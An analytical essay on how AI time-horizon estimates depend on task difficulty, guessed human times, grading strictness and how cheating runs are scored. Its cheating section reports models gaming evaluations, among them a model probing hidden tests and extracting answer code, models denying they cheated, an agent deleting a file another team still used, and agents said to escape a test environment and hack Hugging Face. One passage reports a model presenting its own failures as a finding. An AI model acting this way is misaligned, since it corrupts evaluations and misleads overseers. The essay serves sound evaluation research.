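Further training may bring the quickest gains on the mixed tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that an AI can produce but doesn't produce consistently, and which further training might make more frequent. For example, Li and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B passed 89 percent of their tasks at least once but only 52 percent of single runs, and that reinforcement learning raised the single-run rate to 61 percent. The *Hierarchical Statistical Framework* also cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what an AI can do after training, so today's best-of-six horizon is not a forecast of the single-run horizon a year from now.

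### A typical task or a random task

The uneven difficulty of tasks led to a dispute about whether METR's 80% horizons are far too long. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted a model in which average difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but individual tasks can be much harder or easier than the average for their length. An 80% horizon can then mean two things. Moss's typical horizon is the length at which an AI passes 80 percent of runs at a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it passes 80 percent of runs at tasks of that length picked at random.

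Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of $\beta = 1$ on tasks of typical difficulty. At every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times longer, and a third are as easy as typical tasks ten times shorter.

| Task length | Typical task | Hard task | Easy task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 9% | 91% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 29% | 98% | 69% |
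| 6 minutes | 91% | 50% | 99% | 80% |

At one hour, the hard tasks lower the average pass rate as much as the easy tasks raise it, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are equal. At 15 minutes, the hard tasks lower the average by much more than the easy ones can raise it, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. As a result, the marginal 80% horizon is 6 minutes, while the typical one is 15. For the typical 80% horizon to be ten times the marginal one, the hard third of tasks would have to be as difficult as typical tasks more than 50 times as long, and the easy third as easy as typical tasks less than one-fiftieth as long.

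Moss found gaps of roughly that size in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. For the best AIs in the analysis, the marginal horizon was about 6 minutes, which Moss thought sounded rather short but was willing to believe because an AI often needs a few rounds of correction to get the details right. Since METR doesn't model differences in difficulty, Moss concluded that its figures describe typical tasks and overstate what an AI can do on a random one.

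Kwa and Barry both disputed that conclusion in the comments on Moss's post. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all runs on tasks of a given length, hard and easy alike, without identifying which tasks have average difficulty, so its 80% horizon is closer to the marginal one. Barry added that differences in difficulty affect the shape of METR's curve even though its formula has no term for them. A statistical model needs a separate step to average over difficulty only if it estimates difficulty separately.

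Moss accepted that METR's horizons are not typical ones, but did not accept that they are marginal, calling them "something else entirely" because METR never performs that averaging step. Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point. METR's runs already mix hard and easy tasks, so a curve fitted to them estimates the average success rate directly, to the extent that the logistic shape is right. In the ten-task example, METR's method assigns the all-or-nothing AI 80 percent without any information about which two tasks are hard.

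All three agree that the marginal horizon is the one to estimate, and Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon the same way, as a success rate over tasks drawn at random. The three disagree about its length. For Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's typical horizon as about 110 minutes and the marginal one as 5, compared with METR's figure of 42. Kwa expected METR's figure to be the lowest of the three, because errors in the human times flatten METR's curve. Barry's Bayesian model, which also averages over difficulty, supports Kwa's ordering, since its 80% horizons for recent leading AIs were about twice METR's. Barry noted that the model's 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, and that most of the differences were within the uncertainty.

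Methods that make few assumptions about difficulty also give much longer horizons than Moss's. Gulyas's isotonic regression, which follows the observed success rates at each length, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 22 minutes, compared with Moss's 0.8 minutes. In METR's March note, a local regression gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour before any correction for errors in the human times. Both methods use the same runs as METR, so they cannot show that the tasks resemble real work, but they are strong evidence that Moss's marginal figures are too low for METR's tasks.

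One possible reason is that Moss's model uses the same spread of difficulty at every task length, so the cluster of outliers Moss found among very short tasks could widen the assumed spread for hour-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with length.

### Tasks with only an estimated human time

Barry suspected a different cause, the tasks that no one had completed under timed conditions. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the human time for 29 percent of TH1.1's tasks and for a much larger share of the longest ones. Moss treated these estimates like measured times. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that really takes five, the task will be unusually hard for an AI compared with other one-hour tasks, and the expert's error will appear in Moss's model as a difference in difficulty. Barry fitted the model to both kinds of task but used only those with measured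 times to calculate the spread of difficulty for the horizons.

Barry later estimated that experts' guesses of how long tasks take are less accurate than measured times. These errors cannot explain the whole gap between Moss's horizons and the others, because METR's and Gulyas's curves include the same tasks with the same guessed times.

Barry and Moss are also partly answering different questions. Barry defines the 80% horizon by the time a task takes the people METR hires, so an error in an expert's guess is a flaw in the data that the horizon should exclude. That definition is better for comparing AIs or tracking progress. But a manager deciding what to delegate can usually only guess how long the work would take. Some tasks the manager expects to take an hour will take five, so the AI's success rate on work with a one-hour estimate will be lower than Barry's horizon implies.

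Moss acknowledged that a proper estimate would need to model the human times, using data that METR had not fully released. With only one published time per task, Moss wrote, the results would be "very prior-driven", meaning they would depend mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. Moss thought this was already true of 80% horizons in general. The agreement between Barry's model, METR's curve and the simpler averages suggests that the uncertainty is closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten.

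Differences in difficulty that affect all AIs equally don't change the doubling time, but the guessed times could distort it because they are concentrated among long tasks. As an AI's 80% horizon moves into that range, more of the tasks near it have unreliable lengths, which flattens the curve and could make reliability seem to lag. A consistent bias in the guesses would also affect the 50% horizon. In METR's January notes, Kwa relays a warning from METR colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the guesses for long tasks are systematically too high or too low.

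## Counting or discounting runs that cheat

An AI's time horizon also depends on how METR treats runs that passed by cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids instead of solving the problem within the rules. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, used its intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

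Under METR's standard rule, a cheating run counts as a failure, whatever its automatic score. METR looks for these runs with language models and keyword searches, and staff also flag runs by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle the scores before METR calculates the horizon. A full evaluation has about 1,000 runs, so the result depends heavily on how well the initial flagging catches cheating.

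Cheating that this process misses still counts as success, and asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

METR's concern about cheating goes back to at least June 2025, when METR described "increasingly clear examples" on its tasks.

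### What each treatment assumes

An analyst who has identified the cheating runs can count them as failures, count them as successes or remove them from the data. The right choice depends on something nobody observed, which is how often the model would have passed those runs if it had worked honestly. For tasks of a given length, the honest success rate is

$$p = a + cq$$

Here $a$ is the share of runs that pass honestly, $c$ is the share that cheat, and $q$ is the chance that a cheating run would have passed without cheating. Reviewers can estimate $a$ and $c$, but each treatment has to assume a value for $q$. Suppose a model passes 30 percent of its runs honestly, cheats in 40 percent and fails the other 30 percent:

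| Treatment of cheating runs | Assumed $q$ | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0 | 30% |
| Remove | $a/(1-c)$, or 50% here | 50% |
| Count as successes | 1 | 70% |

The same runs could therefore mean that the model's 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks, the same length or longer.

Counting cheating runs as failures understates the success rate if the model sometimes cheats on tasks it could have done, perhaps because a shortcut is quicker. The rule is still a sensible default, because a run in which the model found the answer key provides no evidence that it could do the task itself.

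Counting cheating runs as failures can also distort the horizon when a strong model cheats on easy tasks. The added failures on short tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon while shortening the 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks can have the same effect.

Counting the runs as successes assumes the opposite, that the model could have passed all of them honestly. This is hard to defend as a measure of ordinary software work, but it makes more sense for someone worried about what a model can achieve by any means, since some exploits take considerable skill. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Even then, the human time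 for the original task is a poor measure of how difficult the exploit was.

Removing the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded on them as often as it did on its honest runs at tasks of the same length. If models tend to cheat when they are stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the estimate is too high. If models mostly cheat because it is easier, even on tasks they could solve honestly, the estimate could be too low.

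Removal also discards data where there is least to spare. When every run at a task cheats, the whole task disappears from the analysis.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4

METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon on the TH1.1 tasks under all three treatments. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. The last column shows the gap between counting cheating runs as failures and counting them as successes.

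| Model | Failures | Removed | Successes | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5–40 h) | 71 h (13–11,400 h) | over 270 h | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 5.7 h | – | about 13 h | about 1.2 |

The GPT-5.4 figures are secondhand and less certain. The 5.7-hour figure comes from an AI-generated news article, credited to Smith, that presents it as a preliminary METR result. The article also wrongly describes a time horizon as how long a model can work on its own. The same outlet reported the 13-hour figure. METR added GPT-5.4 to its page of current measurements on 10 April 2026.

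At METR's average slope, raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent, the two usual choices, shortens a time horizon by 2.3 doublings. Whether runs that cheat are counted or discounted changes GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by twice that much and GPT-5.4's by about half that much.

Removing Sol's cheating runs gives a horizon 2.7 doublings longer than counting them as failures, but the interval is so wide that the estimate is almost useless. The interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. METR explains that removing these runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

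METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but using the judgement as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful of the three for comparing Sol with other models, because METR scores those models by the same rule. But it is a poor estimate of what Sol could do if it never cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds, so an unusually large share of Sol's runs provides little evidence of its honest ability.

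### Why a few long tasks matter so much

The three treatments give such different horizons for Sol partly because TH1.1 has few tasks long enough to challenge Sol. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of its runs on one-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks, it passes 40 percent without cheating, cheats in 30 percent and fails the other 30 percent. With only two task lengths, a logistic curve can match both pass rates exactly.

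| Treatment of cheating runs | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10 h | 2.4 h |
| Remove | 57% | 24 h | 3.2 h |
| Count as successes | 70% | 91 h | 5.3 h |

If there are ten 16-hour tasks and the model cheats in every run on three of them, those three tasks account for the entire difference between 10 and 91 hours.

When the cheating runs count as failures, the 50% horizon lies between the two task lengths, where the data limit how far it can move. When they count as successes, the model passes most tasks even at the longest lengths, so the curve crosses 50% beyond those lengths. The extra passes also flatten the curve, which moves the crossing much further out.

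The 80% horizon moves by 1.2 doublings in this example, compared with 3.1 for the 50% horizon, because it stays between the two task lengths under every treatment. The 80% horizon should generally be less sensitive to cheating on the longest tasks, but it would be more sensitive to cheating on tasks of a few hours or less.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 270-hour estimate is this kind of extrapolation. It is nine times the length of the longest TH1.1 task, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval extending to 40 hours.

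METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from the same month, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so.

*How to game the METR plot* criticises METR's original task set for the same shortage, as it had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay in 2025. If a model had cheated on three of those tasks, more than a fifth of the evidence in that range would have been in doubt.

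### How often models cheat

Cheating rates vary widely between models and also depend on the test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that InternetUA reports from the same test.

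| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's scenarios cover 11 environments, and it runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Its definition of cheating includes some behaviour that would not raise a score in METR's tests. In one run, for example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore cannot show how many METR runs would change from a pass to a fail, but they show that leading models released at about the same time can differ widely in how often they cheat.

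They also suggest that more capable models do not necessarily cheat more. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected among comparable public models. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in about 1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between the two models, but the tests differ too much to measure any decline.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives a better idea of how much cheating can inflate success rates. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of runs on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' success rates as much as fivefold.

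Counting the cheating runs as successes doubles the odds of success for the average model in that study. If all the tasks were the same length, this would lengthen the horizon by about 1.2 doublings at METR's average slope, which is similar to the reported gap for GPT-5.4. If a model's success rate rose fivefold, for example from 10 to 50 percent, its horizon would lengthen by 3.6 doublings.

Instructions can also change how often models cheat. Kouremetis found that cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some runs by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the cheating rates it observes. A model's horizon under the standard rule may therefore depend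 on how clearly METR tells it what is forbidden.

In the Dreadnode study, 37.1 percent of passes under the basic instructions involved cheating, far more than earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found. Kouremetis cites one audit by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from the Cybench benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Different models and setups may explain part of the difference, but a low reported rate can also mean that the auditors missed many cases.

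### Does the rule change the doubling time?

Counting cheating runs as successes would leave the doubling time unchanged if it lengthened every leading model's horizon by the same factor. The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler studied hardly affect the doubling time, because all the models are measured on the same tasks and the errors tend to shift their horizons together. Cheating varies from one model to the next, so counting it as success can change the doubling time.

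From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon grew by one doubling when cheating runs count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, and by at least 4.4 doublings when they count as successes, so the doubling time is more than four times as long under the standard rule. The choice of rule can therefore affect the growth rate as well as the level of the horizon, but two models are far too few for a trend, and both horizon estimates behind the faster growth are doubtful.

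Even one model can noticeably change a longer trend. Suppose seven leading models come out six months apart, and their horizons double every four months when cheating runs count as failures. If counting those runs as successes adds 4.6 doublings to the last model's horizon and none to the others, the fitted doubling time falls to three months.

The rule for cheating runs also affects which models enter the trend, because only frontier models count. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so GPT-5.4 (5.7 hours) and GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours) would not have set records under METR's standard rule. If cheating counted as success, both would have exceeded 12 hours, although Opus 4.6's horizon might also be longer under that rule. The standard rule therefore gives some protection against a sudden false acceleration, because a model that depends heavily on cheating is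 less likely to reach the frontier.

But the standard rule can produce a false acceleration later, when models stop cheating. In the example with one-hour and 16-hour tasks, suppose a new model is no more capable than the old one but never cheats. If it passes half of the 16-hour runs in which the old model cheated, its success rate at that length is 55 percent, compared with 40 percent for the old model, and its 50% horizon is 21 hours instead of 10. At METR's recent doubling time, that increase looks like 3.6 months of progress.

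Better detection would have the opposite effect. If reviewers missed more cheating in older models, those models' horizons are too long compared with recent ones, and progress has been faster than the trend line shows. METR could test this by applying its current checks to the old runs.

The best test of the doubling time would be to fit the whole trend twice on the same models and tasks, counting cheating runs as failures in one fit and as successes in the other. If models now cheat as rarely as Gray Swan's best results suggest, the two trend lines should come closer together, because the counting rule can change the success rate at any task length by at most the share of runs at that length that involve cheating. However, that share has to be low on long tasks in particular. A model that cheated in every run on five of the longest TH1.1 tasks would have an overall cheating rate of only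 about 2 percent, but would have cheated on about a sixth of the tasks of eight hours or more.

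## Automatic tests, partial credit and human review

Even when an AI works honestly, its results depend on how strict the grading is. METR's scoring programs usually give no credit for half-finished work and do not measure qualities they cannot check, such as whether another programmer could maintain the code. Giving partial credit loosens the pass criterion, while review by the people who would have to use the work usually tightens it.

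### Partial credit

Kwa and colleagues tried a looser criterion by fitting the success curve to the raw scores instead of converting them to passes and fails. The 50% horizon is then the task length at which an AI's average score is 0.5. This roughly doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, from 59 minutes to nearly two hours.

An AI that scores 0.6 on every run of a task with a pass mark of 0.8 never passes, but its average score is above 0.5. Kwa and colleagues think continuous scoring overstates the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks averaging 0.5 is easier than matching a person half the time. Continuous scoring does provide more information on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4 percent of its runs.

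Partial credit probably makes growth look faster too. Long tasks are more likely to have graded scores, while the one-step SWAA tasks, which largely determine the oldest models' horizons, are scored only as right or wrong, so partial credit helps newer models more. If it added nothing to GPT-2's horizon and one doubling to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the two models would be about 12 doublings apart instead of 11, and growth would be roughly a tenth faster. That difference is well within the uncertainty of the original doubling time.

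### Code that passes its tests but isn't finished

Automatic tests check whether code behaves correctly. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about documentation, formatting and whether the code will be easy to work with later.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the model had found the human solution online.

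The model passed all the tests in 38 percent of runs. Its success curve on TH1 predicts about 43 percent for tasks of 1.3 hours, so these issues were about as hard for it as METR's own tasks of that length. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one got the core functionality wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish these four, about a third of the time the average issue had taken its original author.

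Four submissions are too few to estimate a rejection rate. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, all four would still be rejected about 6 percent of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than much other software.

Apart from wrong core functionality, problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. At least in this small sample, getting the logic right seems to have had little to do with meeting the project's other standards.

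### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers, more models and much smaller changes. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade AI solutions to 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. Five models wrote the changes, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

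The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, without being told which changes came from people. They accepted 68 percent of these. METR therefore divided each AI's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100 percent means doing as well as the human solutions. After that adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test pass rates on average, and the maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, merge rates were a third to a half of test pass rates.

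METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. This could underrate the AIs. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. But when the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% horizons:

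| Model | By automatic tests | By maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | about 7 |

METR considers the difference in level robust but the difference in trend too noisy to trust. It estimates that the maintainer-based horizon doubles more slowly, but the 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from 158 months longer to 2 months shorter.

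SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to estimating a horizon because it sorts issues into only four broad time ranges. METR assigned each range a single length, which for the shortest range is about 4 minutes. The two horizons of 2 minutes are therefore shorter than any task in the data. They depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so the ratios of 2 and 20 are weak evidence.

Merge rates also rose more slowly than test pass rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year after the adjustment. METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the sample includes only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test pass rates.

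Even a difference of 9.6 points need not mean that the quality of passing changes was declining. Test pass rates in the sample rose by about 28 points a year, and the adjusted merge rate averaged about 57 percent of the test pass rate. At a constant 57 percent, merge rates would have risen by only 16 points a year, 12 fewer than test pass rates. The observed difference is slightly smaller, so maintainers seem to have accepted about the same share of passing changes from newer models as from older ones, or a little more.

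### When a stricter standard is only a level shift

Suppose reviewers accept a share $q$ of the runs that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task. The chance of passing both the tests and the review is then

$$p = q\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon according to the tests. As tasks get shorter, the chance of passing the tests approaches 100 percent, but the chance of passing both can never exceed $q$. Solving for $t$ and dividing by the test-based horizon at the same required success rate gives

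$$\frac{\text{horizon with review}}{\text{horizon by tests}} = \left(\frac{q-p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $q = 0.7$ and a required success rate of 50%, the bracket is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The 50% horizon then falls to 22% of its old value with a shallow slope of $\beta = 0.6$, or to 35% with METR's average slope of 0.87. The 80% horizon doesn't exist in either case, because success never exceeds 70%.

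The table shows what remains of each horizon at other values of $q$.

| Share accepted by reviewers | 50% horizon, β = 0.87 | 80% horizon, β = 0.87 | 50% horizon, β = 0.6 | 80% horizon, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 72% | 84% | 62% |
| 90% | 77% | 45% | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | 56% | none | 43% | none |
| 70% | 35% | none | 22% | none |
| 60% | 16% | none | 7% | none |
| 50% | none | none | none | none |

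Before METR's adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for changes that passed the automatic tests was below 50%. If that rate were the same for tasks of every length, no model would have even a 50% horizon. METR's fits still produce horizons because an ordinary logistic curve always rises above 50% for short enough tasks. An analyst who fitted one to reviewed results could likewise report an 80% horizon for a model that doesn't reach 80% success at any task length.

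Some evidence suggests that AI models' work can fail human review even on very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues had models attempt issues from METR's own code repository and graded the results by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's work. One issue called for simple comments in 10 Python files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. The models failed it in all 30 runs. It is an imperfect example of a short task, though, because a contractor who didn't know the code needed about an hour and a half.

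Human review shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged, only if $q$ is above the required success rate and the same for every model, and the models share one slope. Under these conditions, review shortens horizons more at 80 percent than at 50 percent, so the two trend lines move further apart but remain parallel.

A stricter standard could also make tasks harder without putting a ceiling on the success rate. If it made every task as hard as one three times as long, every horizon, including those at 50% and 80%, would fall to a third of its original length, but there would still be an 80% horizon.

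If $q$ rises as models improve, the horizon with review grows faster than the test-based horizon. Suppose the test-based 50% horizon doubles every six months and $q$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 over two years. Better test results then give four doublings, and with $\beta = 0.87$ the higher acceptance rate adds another 1.8, so the horizon with review doubles every 4.1 months. A rise in $q$ from 0.85 to 0.95 would also add 1.8 doublings to the 80% horizon. This extra growth ends once reviewers accept everything that passes the tests.

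A falling $q$ slows growth instead. It could fall if developers trained models so heavily on automatic tests that other qualities of the work suffered. It could also fall if reviewers reject more of the work on long tasks, where there is more to get wrong. The acceptance rate would then drop as the AI's horizon grew, even if its work on tasks of any given length stayed as good.

METR's two studies offer tentative evidence of that pattern. The human solutions in the SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 sample, where no submission was ready to merge. However, the studies used different reviewers and mostly different models. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a failure, while the maintainers in the SWE-bench study ignored them.

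### Workers' ratings at three levels of quality

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of human-reviewed AI work outside software in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and had 41 language models write answers to realistic examples. Workers with relevant experience gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge each answer. A 7 means the answer is usable without edits but only just good enough, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

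Because the same answers have ratings at all three levels, the effect of a stricter standard is easy to see:

| Standard | Success across all models | Horizon doubling time | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just good enough, or better | 60% | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Average worker, or better | 49.7% | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

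By the doubling time, progress is fastest at the strictest standard. By the failure rate, it is slowest. Both follow from the same ratings, and the slope of the success curve explains much of the conflict. For a logistic curve with a constant slope,

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\beta \ln 2}{g}$$

where $g$ is the monthly rise in the logarithm of the odds of success on a task of fixed length. A shallow curve gives a short doubling time even when success improves slowly, because a small rise in success moves the point where the curve crosses 50 percent a long way.

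The curves in this survey are very shallow, with $\beta$ about 0.12 in natural logarithms, compared with METR's average of 0.87. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60 to 70 percent. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, the 60% horizon grew almost 50-fold over that period. On a curve with METR's average slope, the same improvement in odds would have lengthened the horizon by only two thirds.

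Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by success rates. Their failure rates also need careful interpretation, because the same improvement in the odds of success makes the failure rate fall proportionally half as fast when success is at 30 percent as when it is at 60 percent. A stricter standard starts from lower success, so its failure rate will fall more slowly at first even if the odds improve just as fast.

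The shallow slope also makes the required success rate matter far more than it does on METR's tasks. The best models reached 60% success on 1.5-hour tasks by mid-2024, but their 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes during the period. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in the human times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference from METR's slope. They suspect that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks have more clearly defined answers.

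Their fitted curves also provide a rough test of whether reviewers accept the same share of work at every task length. Of the answers that were at least good enough, the share that also matched an average worker was about 85 percent on 10-minute tasks and 81 percent on 17-hour tasks. The share that was better than an average worker fell from 48 to 43 percent. Both shares change little with task length, so the formula's assumption of a constant $q$ is reasonable for this kind of work.

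The shares do not seem to be constant over time, though. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trends continue to 2030, models will give answers that are at least good enough on 88 to 97 percent of tasks and better than an average worker's on 78 to 91 percent. Roughly nine in ten acceptable answers would then be better than an average worker's, up from 45 percent in the survey. In the formula, $q$ would be rising, and the success rate under the stricter standard would be getting closer to the rate under the looser one.

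These ratings are weak evidence about performance on long projects. Each prompt contained all the information the models needed, and they had to answer in no more than 700 words. A worker who reads a short answer may also miss problems that would appear when someone tried to use it.

### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, applied a stricter standard when it tested models on its own employees' work. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch listed its requirements for each task and judged the models by the standards it applies to employees.

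In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

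Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. In November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met it, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The first round shows how much the two kinds of scoring can differ. The best models would be past the 50 percent mark with partial credit, but they passed nothing when the work had to be acceptable as it stood. Under that rule, they would have no horizon at any success rate.

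The strict rule can also hide progress for a long time and then exaggerate it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an AI meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65 percent per requirement, it meets all ten in about 1 percent of runs, and at 93 percent, in about half. Real requirements are not independent, which raises the chance of meeting them all, but the pass rate would still stay low through most of the improvement in individual requirements and then climb steeply.

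Epoch's choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its pass rate will stay near zero however fast AI improves. The result is good evidence that current models cannot do many of Epoch's tasks unaided, but it can't be used to measure a trend.

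The Remote Labor Index provides a short record of results over time for paid freelance work. It tests whether AI can complete online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. If METR's average slope applied to these projects, that rise would mean about 3.3 doublings of the horizon in nine months, or one every 2.7 months. The slope could easily be different, but these results show no sign that success at complete projects has stalled.

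### Human work fails review too

Reviewers accepted only 68 percent of human solutions that other maintainers had already merged. A person who always produced work of that quality would have no 80% horizon, so part of the ceiling on AI horizons comes from the reviewers rather than the AI.

Some of those rejections reflect differences in taste. The maintainers judged that the human solutions were, on average, about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted a change as a pass if it was at least 80 percent of the way there, about 85 percent of the human solutions passed. The AIs' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so the maintainers' objections to small details do not explain the gap.

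Pass rates also depend on who reviews the work. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to METR's own issues, scores from different maintainers correlated at 88 to 91 percent, while those from different contractors correlated at only 50 to 60 percent. An inconsistent reviewer lowers the highest pass rate that even perfect work can achieve.

Human developers also rarely have to get their changes right on the first try, a point made about METR's results on the software blog emptysqua.re. METR agrees that the rejected changes do not show a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

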